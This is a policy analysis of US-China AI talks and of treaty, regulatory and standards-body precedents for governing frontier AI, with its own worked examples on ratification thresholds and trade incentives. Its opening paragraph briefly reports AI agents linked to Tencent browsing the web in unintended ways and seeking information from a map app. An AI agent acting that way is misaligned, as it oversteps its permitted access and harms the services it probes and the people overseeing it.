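Reports may also flow mainly from the United States to China. Most of the known incidents come from American companies, while Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Chan told AFP. In October 2026 outside researchers reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent admitted that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways, but denied deliberate targeting and said the activity came from its tests of other companies' models. If Washington sent regular alerts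 and received none, American officials would have to guess whether China had no incidents or was hiding them, which would do little to build confidence.

### How much the relationship can bear

Most experts who commented on the talks expected modest results. McGuire thought the September agreement might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could accommodate, though he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about risk. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Fudan University in Shanghai was more hopeful after the Beijing summit and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising (Fudan University (2026)).

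Trump's announcement of joint guardrails went further than McGuire's limit would allow, but it is poor evidence against him until the guardrails have some content. The more limited steps have survived strain. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures, but China did not cancel the meeting, and Xi welcomed Trump at the airport on 18 November.

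Much of the confidence between Washington and Beijing depends on the two presidents personally. Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. But Trump has about two years left in office, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Guo Shan, an economist at the research firm Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University concluded that the elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. These views are compatible. Personal rapport may be enough for a hotline, since either side would lose little by abandoning it, but a five-year limit on training would require each government to have confidence in people who have not yet taken office.

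As of early December, the two presidents plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 30 November three American departments warned companies that six recent Chinese decrees had made business in China riskier, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Reuters expected the presidents to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce at the summit. The governments could also use the meeting to decide who will staff the incident channel and what it should cover, but trade is more urgent because the truce expires on 10 January 2027.

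## Treaty precedents and who had to join

If the United States and China went beyond an incident channel and negotiated a treaty on frontier AI, they would have to decide who must ratify it before it binds anyone. This provision, called the entry-into-force clause, can name particular states, set a minimum number of ratifications, or require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of the problem. Between them, the nuclear, ozone and climate treaties used all three methods, and the wording often determined which governments had the most bargaining power.

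### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed controlling the technology by treaty. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and license and inspect the rest. No great power would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

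The Soviet Union instead wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before inspections began. It also refused to give up its veto and suspected that foreign inspectors would spy. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

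The Baruch Plan never became a treaty, so it had no entry-into-force clause, but it could not have worked without the Soviet Union. It asked the Soviet government to stop its atomic weapons programme while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make them. China could similarly object to an AI treaty that preserved the American lead.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The agency would help countries use nuclear technology peacefully and check that they did not divert it to weapons. The United States led the effort to create it, and the Soviet Union joined the negotiations.

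The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. This guaranteed the Agency some powerful members without letting any one of the five block it. The Statute entered into force in July 1957, nine months after governments approved it.

The great powers could agree on the International Atomic Energy Agency because it did not restrict their nuclear weapons. It inspected only countries that had accepted "safeguards", or checks on nuclear material and equipment, often as a condition of foreign help. A state that did not join went without the Agency's assistance but faced no other penalty.

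### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), divides its members by a cut-off date. A country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Five had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The main obligations are these:

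- Nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to make them.
- The other members may not acquire nuclear weapons, and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.
- No member may supply nuclear material, or specialised equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.
- All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and all must negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

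The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories had ratified it. The three named countries were its depositaries, the governments that keep the official documents. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. China and France joined only in 1992.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could start without China and France because most of its restrictions fell on countries that had no bomb. But a supplier outside the treaty could still help others get one, and China is widely believed to have given Pakistan a weapon design in the early 1980s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty's rule on nuclear exports made foreign technology harder for them to obtain, though not impossible.

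The rule that nuclear suppliers sell only to buyers who accept inspections is the best nuclear precedent for selling AI chips on the same condition. It applies to non-members too, so a country can't escape the condition by refusing to sign. The rule's force depends on the buyer's need for further supplies. A reactor needs new fuel, but a chip works for years after delivery, so a chip seller loses much of its power over the buyer once the chips arrive.

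Safeguards also had a serious gap, because inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT but ran a secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it. An AI agreement would face the same problem with secret data centres.

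### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s scientists established that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, were destroying the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for controls, while the European Community, whose companies were large producers, was more hesitant. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

Under *Article 16* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the UN Environment Programme, the treaty could take effect only after at least eleven parties had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. Enough countries ratified for it to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date allowed. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries ratified at first, including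 all the major producers. Every country had joined by 2009.

Members report their production and trade, and must license imports and exports of the chemicals, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. The original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, put growing pressure on countries that stayed outside:

1. Within a year of the protocol's start, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members.
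2. Within three years they had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban those imports as well.
3. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

Members also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-members. But a non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it fully met the protocol's limits.

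Duncan Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of these measures. Some mainly wanted to bring in as many countries as possible, while others wanted to stop companies from moving production to countries without controls.

### Barrett's account of why countries joined

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, considers incentives the most important reason for the Montreal Protocol's success. Barrett (2009) explains in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that poorer countries could expect payments towards the cost of complying, while countries that stayed out could expect to lose trade. The threat of trade restrictions was so credible that members never had to carry it out. The protocol also covered both consumption and production, gave developing countries more time to comply, and set permanent limits instead of short-term targets.

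The trade rules became more powerful as countries joined. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett's account is that each new member shrank the market left to the others, until staying out became too costly. A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a country would lose 10 if it could trade with nobody, and complying with the treaty costs 4. If a share *s* of the world market is already inside, staying out costs 10*s*. Joining costs 10(1 − *s*) in lost trade with outsiders, plus 4 for compliance. Joining is the cheaper choice when

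10*s* ≥ 10(1 − *s*) + 4, or *s* ≥ 0.7

A payment of 2 towards the cost of compliance would lower the required share to 0.6. This helps explain why a clause based on share of consumption suited the Montreal Protocol. Members accounted for two-thirds of consumption from the first day, so exclusion already hurt outsiders more than it hurt members.

Members must also be willing to carry out a threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example from trade law. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared lawful tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to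 begin.

*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an Institute of Directors article by Barrett and co-authors, describes a similar effect in MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. Members can refuse port access to ships that don't meet its technical standards, so shipowners have more reason to comply as more ports apply the rule. The Brussels effect works in much the same way.

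### How Kyoto gave Russia the deciding vote

The European Union was the main supporter of the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997 to limit greenhouse gases. The clause on when the protocol would take effect, quoted in the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, required ratification by at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention. These had to include enough of the industrialised countries on the convention's list to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. China ratified in 2002 and counted towards the 55 parties, but not towards the percentage, because it was not on the list.

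President Bush withdrew American support for the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The official emissions table in UNFCCC (1997), a report of the UN climate convention, lists the United States at 36.1 per cent of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, Russia at 17.4, Japan at 8.5 and Australia at 2.1. The next table is calculated from emissions in tonnes, so a few results differ slightly from sums of these rounded percentages.

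| Listed countries that ratify | Share of 1990 emissions | Is 55% reached? |
|---|---|---|
| All except Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| All except the United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |
| All except the United States and Japan | 55.3% | Barely |
| All except the United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |

No country had a veto over the Kyoto Protocol at the start. After the United States left, Russia had one, because the remaining countries could not make up its 17.4 percentage points. Japan was almost as important, and became indispensable when Australia also stayed out. Australia did not ratify until December 2007, according to *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2010).

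The remaining governments used this power to bargain. Barrett reports that Canada and Japan, worried that industry would move to countries without limits, insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. Russia already had a favourable target, since its emissions had fallen far below the permitted level and it could sell the surplus, but the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Putin said he would speed up ratification.

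Russia's ratification in November 2004 raised the share from about 44 to about 62 per cent. The protocol then became binding on its 128 parties on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption (UN News, *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*).

The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out. Industrialised members reported their emissions, and expert teams reviewed the reports. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Barrett's *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) criticised the agreement's lack of enforcement, and Canada's case later supported this criticism. Canada had promised to cut emissions by 6 per cent from the 1990 level, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above that target. It eventually withdrew without penalty.

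Barrett argues that an effective climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require large changes in behaviour. A treaty can easily meet one or two of these conditions by giving up another. China and India could readily join the Kyoto Protocol because it required no cuts from them. The Strategic Foresight Group's plan for AI could attract China for a similar reason.

### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

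Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests began at the UN-backed Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the five recognised nuclear powers made deals with one another on what the treaty would cover and how to verify it. By 1996 the preamble was one of the few parts other countries still hoped to influence. India refused to accept the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

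The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. The list, in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), includes countries that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. According to a Canadian government page, *Entry into Force (EIF) of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the drafters wanted every country with such reactors to join, including India, Israel and Pakistan. But requiring all 44 states to ratify also gave each of them a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

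NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a tracker last updated in April 2026, counted 178 ratifications and eight states whose required ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which brings the number of missing states to nine. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), a collection of treaty texts, still lists the ban as "not in force".

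States that have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty hold regular conferences on facilitating its entry into force, but they cannot waive the requirement for the missing ratifications. The conference's *Draft Final Declaration* (2025) acknowledged that the prospect of entry into force was unclear. States outside the treaty face no trade restrictions.

The treaty's worldwide network of sensors already works and has detected North Korea's tests. On-site inspections, however, must wait for entry into force. They would work like this:

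1. A member requests an inspection, and the suspected state has 72 hours to reply to questions.
2. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council votes within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 members must approve.
3. Inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They can stay for 60 days, and the Council can extend this by up to 70.
4. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets, but if it restricts access it must try to show in other ways that it has complied.

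AI negotiators could borrow several of these rules, especially the protection for secrets and the short deadlines. They could also build the verification system before the treaty takes effect, as the test ban's negotiators chose to do. They would have good reason not to copy the test ban's entry-into-force clause, which requires all 44 named states to ratify. If each state had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent for three states.

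### A share-based clause for AI

Like the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, an AI treaty could require ratification by countries that together hold a minimum share of the world's AI computing power before it takes effect. In March 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of that power, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries had 10 per cent. With those shares, the United States could meet any threshold up to 75 per cent alone. China's ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were above 85 per cent, the combined share of all other countries, including the United States.

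Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, the newest, gives the United States 72 per cent and China about 10, leaving 18 for the rest. The two estimates use different methods, so any differences may not reflect a real trend.

| | March 2025 shares | October 2026 shares |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone can meet a threshold of | up to 75% | up to 72% |
| The United States and China can meet one of | up to 90% | up to 82% |
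| The United States is indispensable | above 25% | above 28% |
| China is indispensable | above 85% | above 90% |

Under either estimate, the United States alone could meet both Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold and Montreal's two-thirds threshold. If a treaty also required a minimum number of ratifications, such as Montreal's eleven, it could still take effect without China, because ten American allies could ratify alongside the United States.

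Raising the threshold to secure China's participation would also give other countries a veto that the drafters never intended. With the October 2026 shares, a threshold of 91 per cent would require China, but the United States and China together hold only 82 per cent. Countries holding at least half of the remaining 18 points between them would also have to join, so any group with more than nine points could block the treaty.

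An AI treaty could face the same situation as Kyoto. If the United States refused to join, the remaining countries would have 28 per cent of the world's computing power, or 18 per cent without China. If the treaty's threshold for taking effect were above 18 and up to 28 per cent, China's decision to join would then be decisive. Such a treaty could take effect without binding most frontier developers, so it would do little to reduce the danger.

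### Why a treaty that needs China must name it

A share threshold is a poor way to make China's membership necessary because nobody knows China's exact share. Both 10 and 12 per cent are plausible, and with a threshold of 89 per cent, other countries could reach it without China in the first case but not in the second. Governments would also have to decide whether to count chips by location, owner or user. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols avoided later arguments by using shares from a fixed past year, but such figures would soon be a poor measure of who trains the strongest models.

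The clause could solve this directly by requiring the United States and China to ratify, along with a modest number of other countries. If the drafters also wanted the European Union, they would have to name it too. Its share in March 2025 was about 4.4 per cent, so only a threshold of about 96 per cent or more would make its ratification necessary. They would also need a rule, like one in UNEP's text of the Montreal Protocol, that the Union's ratification does not count in addition to its members'.

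The NPT and the test ban could each take effect only after certain named states had ratified them. The three governments named in the NPT all supported it, and it took effect. The test ban has not, because several of the states it named had refused to join or had strong reasons to delay. Naming China in an AI treaty therefore makes sense only after China has accepted the main terms. Naming it earlier would let China block the treaty for everyone else, including countries that could usefully begin among themselves.

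An entry-into-force clause also determines only when a treaty starts. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty doesn't end because its membership falls below the number it needed to begin. China could ratify, let the treaty take effect for the United States, and later withdraw. The NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice and the test ban treaty on six months', both only if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests. An AI treaty that depended on both China and the United States remaining members would need a separate provision releasing each from its limits if the other left.

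### Could trade measures bring China in?

The Montreal Protocol's success suggests that an AI treaty could attract China without giving it a veto, if members denied chips and market access to countries that stayed outside. The United States alone has over 70 per cent of the world's computing power, more than the share needed in the earlier example of trade and compliance costs.

The members would have less leverage over China, because it already does without many American chips. Suppose complete exclusion would cost China only 4 more than existing restrictions do, and accepting a strict limit on training would cost it 6. Even if every other country joined, China would lose less by staying outside, so the threat of trade restrictions on that scale would not be enough to make it join. A payment of 2 or more, perhaps in chips, could make joining worthwhile. If members only had to accept a mild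 duty to test models, at a compliance cost of 1, China would have reason to join once about 63 per cent of the market was inside.

American chip controls also lack an important exception found in the Montreal Protocol, which let countries that had not joined keep trading if they met its limits on ozone-depleting substances.

Trade measures have little effect on open-weight models. Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border, but people can download a model for free, and its developer may lose no revenue when a country bans it. Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy in a climate treaty covering the whole economy. He preferred separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. The same approach to AI would handle chip sales, which governments can control, separately from published models, which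 they mostly cannot.

### How well the precedents fit AI

| | Detectability | Producers | Military value | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Good for declared material, weaker for secret sites | Few states | Very high | Slow |
| Nuclear tests | Good for all but very small explosions | Few states | High | Slow |
| CFCs | Good, from trade records and air samples | Few chemical companies | Very low | Slow |
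| Greenhouse gases | Fairly good for national totals | Almost everyone | Mostly indirect | Slow |
| Frontier AI | Fair for large training runs, poor for small ones | Few companies, mostly American or Chinese | Potentially very high | Very fast |

AI training is harder to detect than nuclear tests or CFC emissions. A nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and in the 2010s they discovered unreported emissions of CFC-11 and traced much of the increase to eastern China. No sensor outside a data centre can similarly identify which model its chips are training. Nuclear inspectors can also check whether plutonium is missing, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, but someone can copy a model's parameters without removing or changing the original.

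AI has few producers, so regulating it looks most like protecting the ozone layer and much easier than limiting climate change. But chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol assured them of a market for these. OpenAI and DeepSeek have no comparable substitute to sell if a treaty forbids stronger models. A safer model with the same abilities might be one, but developers don't yet know how to guarantee its safety.

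The Montreal Protocol is a poor guide to a strict limit on AI, mainly because AI has military value and no government expected CFCs to help it win a war. The nuclear treaties are closer precedents, but the NPT mostly restrained countries without the bomb. The two superpowers kept enlarging their combined arsenal until the mid-1980s, despite their promise to negotiate in good faith. A similar AI treaty could keep advanced models from spreading to new countries while the United States and China continued to race. It would also be harder to enforce, because copying a published model takes far less effort than building a bomb. The failed Baruch Plan is the nuclear precedent closest to a halt that binds the leading countries.

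The earlier treaties all dealt with slower technologies. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a compute threshold written into a treaty would be about four times too lenient after the fifteen months Montreal took to enter into force, about six times too lenient after the NPT's twenty months, and more than 2,500 times too lenient after Kyoto's just over seven years.

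The earlier treaties differ in how easily members can revise their rules. Under the test ban, a single member can block an amendment by voting against it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster method for chemicals it already covers: a two-thirds majority, subject to further voting conditions, can tighten the limits for every member through an "adjustment" that needs no new ratification. Members used this method in 2007 to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, which are substitutes for CFCs. The United States and China would probably each want a veto over any such change to an AI threshold. A veto would slow changes, but they might not join without one.

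## Precedents from standards bodies and regulators' networks

Governments can also spread a rule without negotiating a new treaty first. In aviation, banking, foreign bribery and money laundering, the United States acted alone or with a few partners, and its main competitors later accepted similar rules. Acceptance took eleven months in banking and twenty years in bribery. The difference depended largely on whether foreign companies needed something that Washington could withhold.

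### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. They are presumptively binding on its members, but ICAO cannot stop an unsafe airline from flying. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then began to check whether foreign governments were enforcing ICAO's standards. The programme dates from August 1992 and works like this, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* and related documents:

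1. The FAA assesses a country's aviation authority, not its individual airlines. It looks at eight elements, including the country's laws, the training of its inspectors and its ability to resolve safety problems.
2. It publishes a rating. Category 1 means that the country meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means that it does not.
3. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones.

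According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Costa Rica had held a Category 1 rating since 1996 but lost it after an assessment in 2018.

The programme cost the United States little, because American airlines already had to meet ICAO's standards. The FAA paid for the assessments, and some American airlines lost business with foreign partners. From 2021 to 2023, while Mexico was in Category 2, Delta could not sell seats on Aeroméxico's flights under Delta flight numbers.

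The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, but by 1992 both Russia and China belonged. Neither had to accept an American standard, because the FAA was enforcing ICAO's. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that China has a similar rule, recognising foreign crew licences and aircraft safety certificates only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

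### Banking

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do. Banks with less capital can lend more cheaply but fail more easily. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. It feared that foreign banks would then undercut them, so it asked for a common international standard (Amrein, 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). Japanese banks were the main worry because they held much less capital and controlled about an eighth of American banking assets.

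In 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, suggested to other central bank governors that banks hold capital of at least 5 per cent of their assets. The governors rejected the proposal. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from leading economies, kept working on capital standards without reaching agreement.

American and British regulators then bypassed the Committee and, after three months of talks, announced a common measure of capital on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) gave its main aim as convergence among countries with major banking centres. Japan joined the agreement later that year. Faced with a deal among the countries with the largest financial centres, the Basel Committee agreed on a common framework in December, and central bank governors adopted it in 1988.

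The Basel Accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has 100 in government bonds weighted at zero, 100 in loans to other banks weighted at 20 per cent, and 100 in loans to companies weighted at 100 per cent. Its weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 100 = 120, so it needs at least 9.6 in capital.

The American and British governments had leverage because foreign banks needed their regulators' permission to do business in New York and London. The cost to their own banks was limited because the Accord let banks count some subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts, toward the capital minimum. Many American and British banks would otherwise have fallen short. Japan, the chief commercial rival, had agreed within the year. China did not join the Basel Committee until 2009.

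The process took longer than the eleven months between the bilateral deal and the wider one. European officials had worked on risk weights in the 1970s, and the Basel Committee had been comparing banks' capital since 1984. The IMF (1996) attributed the Committee's success to its small and stable membership, its consultation of banks and its decision to leave enforcement to national supervisors. Countries outside the Committee also adopted the Accord. But under the Accord, banks learned to choose assets whose official weight understated their risk, and compute thresholds share this weakness.

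### Foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials for business. No other major exporter had such a law. West Germany and France let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

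American companies complained that they were losing contracts. The economist James Hines found in 1995 that American investment and aircraft exports had declined after 1977 in countries where bribery was common, although earlier research on trade had found little effect. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an agreement with other members of the OECD. The members signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in 1999.

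The United States had little leverage over a German company bidding for a contract in Indonesia, so it relied mostly on persuasion, helped in the 1990s by corruption scandals that embarrassed European governments. It had more legal power over foreign companies listed on American exchanges, and it used that power more aggressively after the convention was in place. In 2008, for example, the German company Siemens paid American authorities $800 million.

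America's main commercial rivals in 1977, including West Germany, France and Japan, all eventually accepted the rule. China has never joined the convention, although it made foreign bribery a crime in 2011. In February 2025 President Trump paused new enforcement of the American law for several months, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Opponents of a frontier AI rule that binds only American developers make the same argument. The bribery case partly supports them, but it also shows that Congress can keep a costly unilateral rule in force for twenty years.

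### Money laundering

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. It has 40 members and does not rest on a treaty. Its main instrument is a pair of public lists:

1. Evaluators from other countries examine a government's laws and how well they work in practice.
2. If they find serious weaknesses, the government agrees to an action plan with deadlines and the FATF puts the country on its "grey list".
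3. When the country has completed the plan, the FATF sends a team to confirm this and then removes it from the list.
4. Countries with the most serious weaknesses go on a "black list". The FATF asks its members to check their transactions more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

In June, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to its grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia (FATF, 2026). It removed four more countries on 30 October, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), while Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list.

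Investors and banks react when the FATF grey-lists a country, even though the FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to everyone from that country and American law does not require it. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found that capital flowing into listed countries fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The Shift News, in *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted*, interprets this as a share of quarterly GDP, or about €247 million for Malta.

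*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. This is probably the better estimate of the list's own effect. The study also compared flows just before and just after each announcement, when a country's underlying weaknesses had not changed, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

The FATF's leverage comes from access to large financial centres, above all to dollar banking. American banks bear the cost of the checks, and the United States must undergo evaluation too. In 2016 evaluators gave it the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, yet the FATF did not grey-list it. A new evaluation of the United States was due for publication in December 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

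Russia was on the FATF's first black list in 2000. It passed a law against money laundering, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. China joined in 2007. Russia is the best evidence that listing can get a large country to change its laws, but at the time Russia badly wanted foreign capital and good relations with the West. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stands, but Russia is on neither of the FATF's lists.

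### How far the four cases apply to AI

| | What the leader paid | What it could withhold | Chief rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Assessments; some lost airline partnerships | New flights to the United States | The Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970; China is a member |
| Banking | More capital for its own banks | Business in New York and London | Japan agreed in 1987 |
| Bribery | Probably some lost contracts | Little before 1997 | West European countries and Japan signed in 1997; China has not |
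| Money laundering | Checks by its own banks; evaluation of its own laws | Easy access to dollar banking | Russia joined in 2003 and is suspended; China joined in 2007 |

In aviation and finance, foreign companies needed access to something the United States controlled. A Colombian airline that serves New York has to use an American airport, and a Japanese bank that lends in dollars needs American banks. But DeepSeek can train a model in China and publish it online without American permission. The closest equivalents in AI are American control over chip exports and Europe's control over its market, and both affect third countries more than they affect China.

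Rivals also joined because the rules did not threaten their security. Capital requirements cost Japanese banks money, and safer planes were good for everyone. A mild frontier AI rule, such as a duty to report incidents, could spread in this way, but a limit on training is less likely to because of AI's potential military value.

### Who votes on ISO, IEC and ITU standards

Much of the detail in rules like these comes from technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, in a subcommittee called SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. The American member of ISO is a private institute, while China's is a government agency. The European Union has no vote, but its member states each have their own. A standard goes through these stages:

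1. A national body proposes a standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree to start, and usually at least five must offer experts.
2. The experts, many of whom work for companies, write a draft and revise it until they reach broad agreement.
3. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are negative.
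4. If the draft needs technical changes, the national bodies vote once more on a final text before publication.

If 40 countries vote, the limit on negative votes allows eleven to block a draft that the other 29 support. The United States and China would need nine other countries to block it, whereas the European Union's members have enough votes if they act as a group.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states. Companies can join its study groups and propose standards, which the ITU calls recommendations. The ITU posts the draft of an ordinary technical text for four weeks and approves it if nobody raises a substantive objection. If a text affects regulation or policy, the ITU consults governments first, and a single government at the final meeting can block approval.

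### How voluntary standards gain force

ISO and the ITU cannot make anyone follow their standards. Governments and customers can do so in several ways:

- **Law.** Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a European standard approved for the purpose benefits from a presumption that it meets the matching legal duty. It may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough.
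- **Procurement.** A ministry or a large company can require certification from its suppliers. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems, could become compulsory in practice for anyone who wants to sell to them.
- **Trade rules.** The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade tells governments to base their product regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that ignores one has to be ready to justify its own rule.

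The trade agreement covers goods, and it is unsettled whether a model that people download or use online counts as one. The agreement therefore supports AI standards less strongly than it supports standards for toys or machinery.

### American, Chinese and European participation

The United States and China both take part in SC 42. The American National Standards Institute has provided its secretariat since the subcommittee began in 2017, and China hosted the first meeting in Beijing in 2018. American experts come mostly from companies, with support from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. China's participation is more centrally organised, although companies such as Huawei supply many of the experts. Chinese companies have also proposed facial recognition standards at the ITU. The American government has generally preferred bodies where industry has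 more influence.

European countries vote in SC 42 but also write their own standards through two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC. In 2023 the European Commission asked these bodies for standards to support the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The Europeans found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match what the Act requires of a company's quality management, so they began a separate standard. The work ran late, which was one reason the Union postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission's request did not cover frontier models, for which the Code of Practice serves in place of standards.

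The three powers therefore already vote on AI texts in a shared forum, which is more than any treaty negotiation has achieved. But these texts mostly cover terminology, risk management and quality, and a country can vote for them without restricting its developers.

### What standards bodies cannot do

ISO, the IEC and the ITU have no inspectors in data centres and no power to fine a company, and they could not stop a training run even if every member wanted to. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has shown an auditor that it has a process for managing AI risks, but the auditor does not certify that a particular model is safe. If the company loses its certificate, it can continue training unless a law or contract says otherwise.

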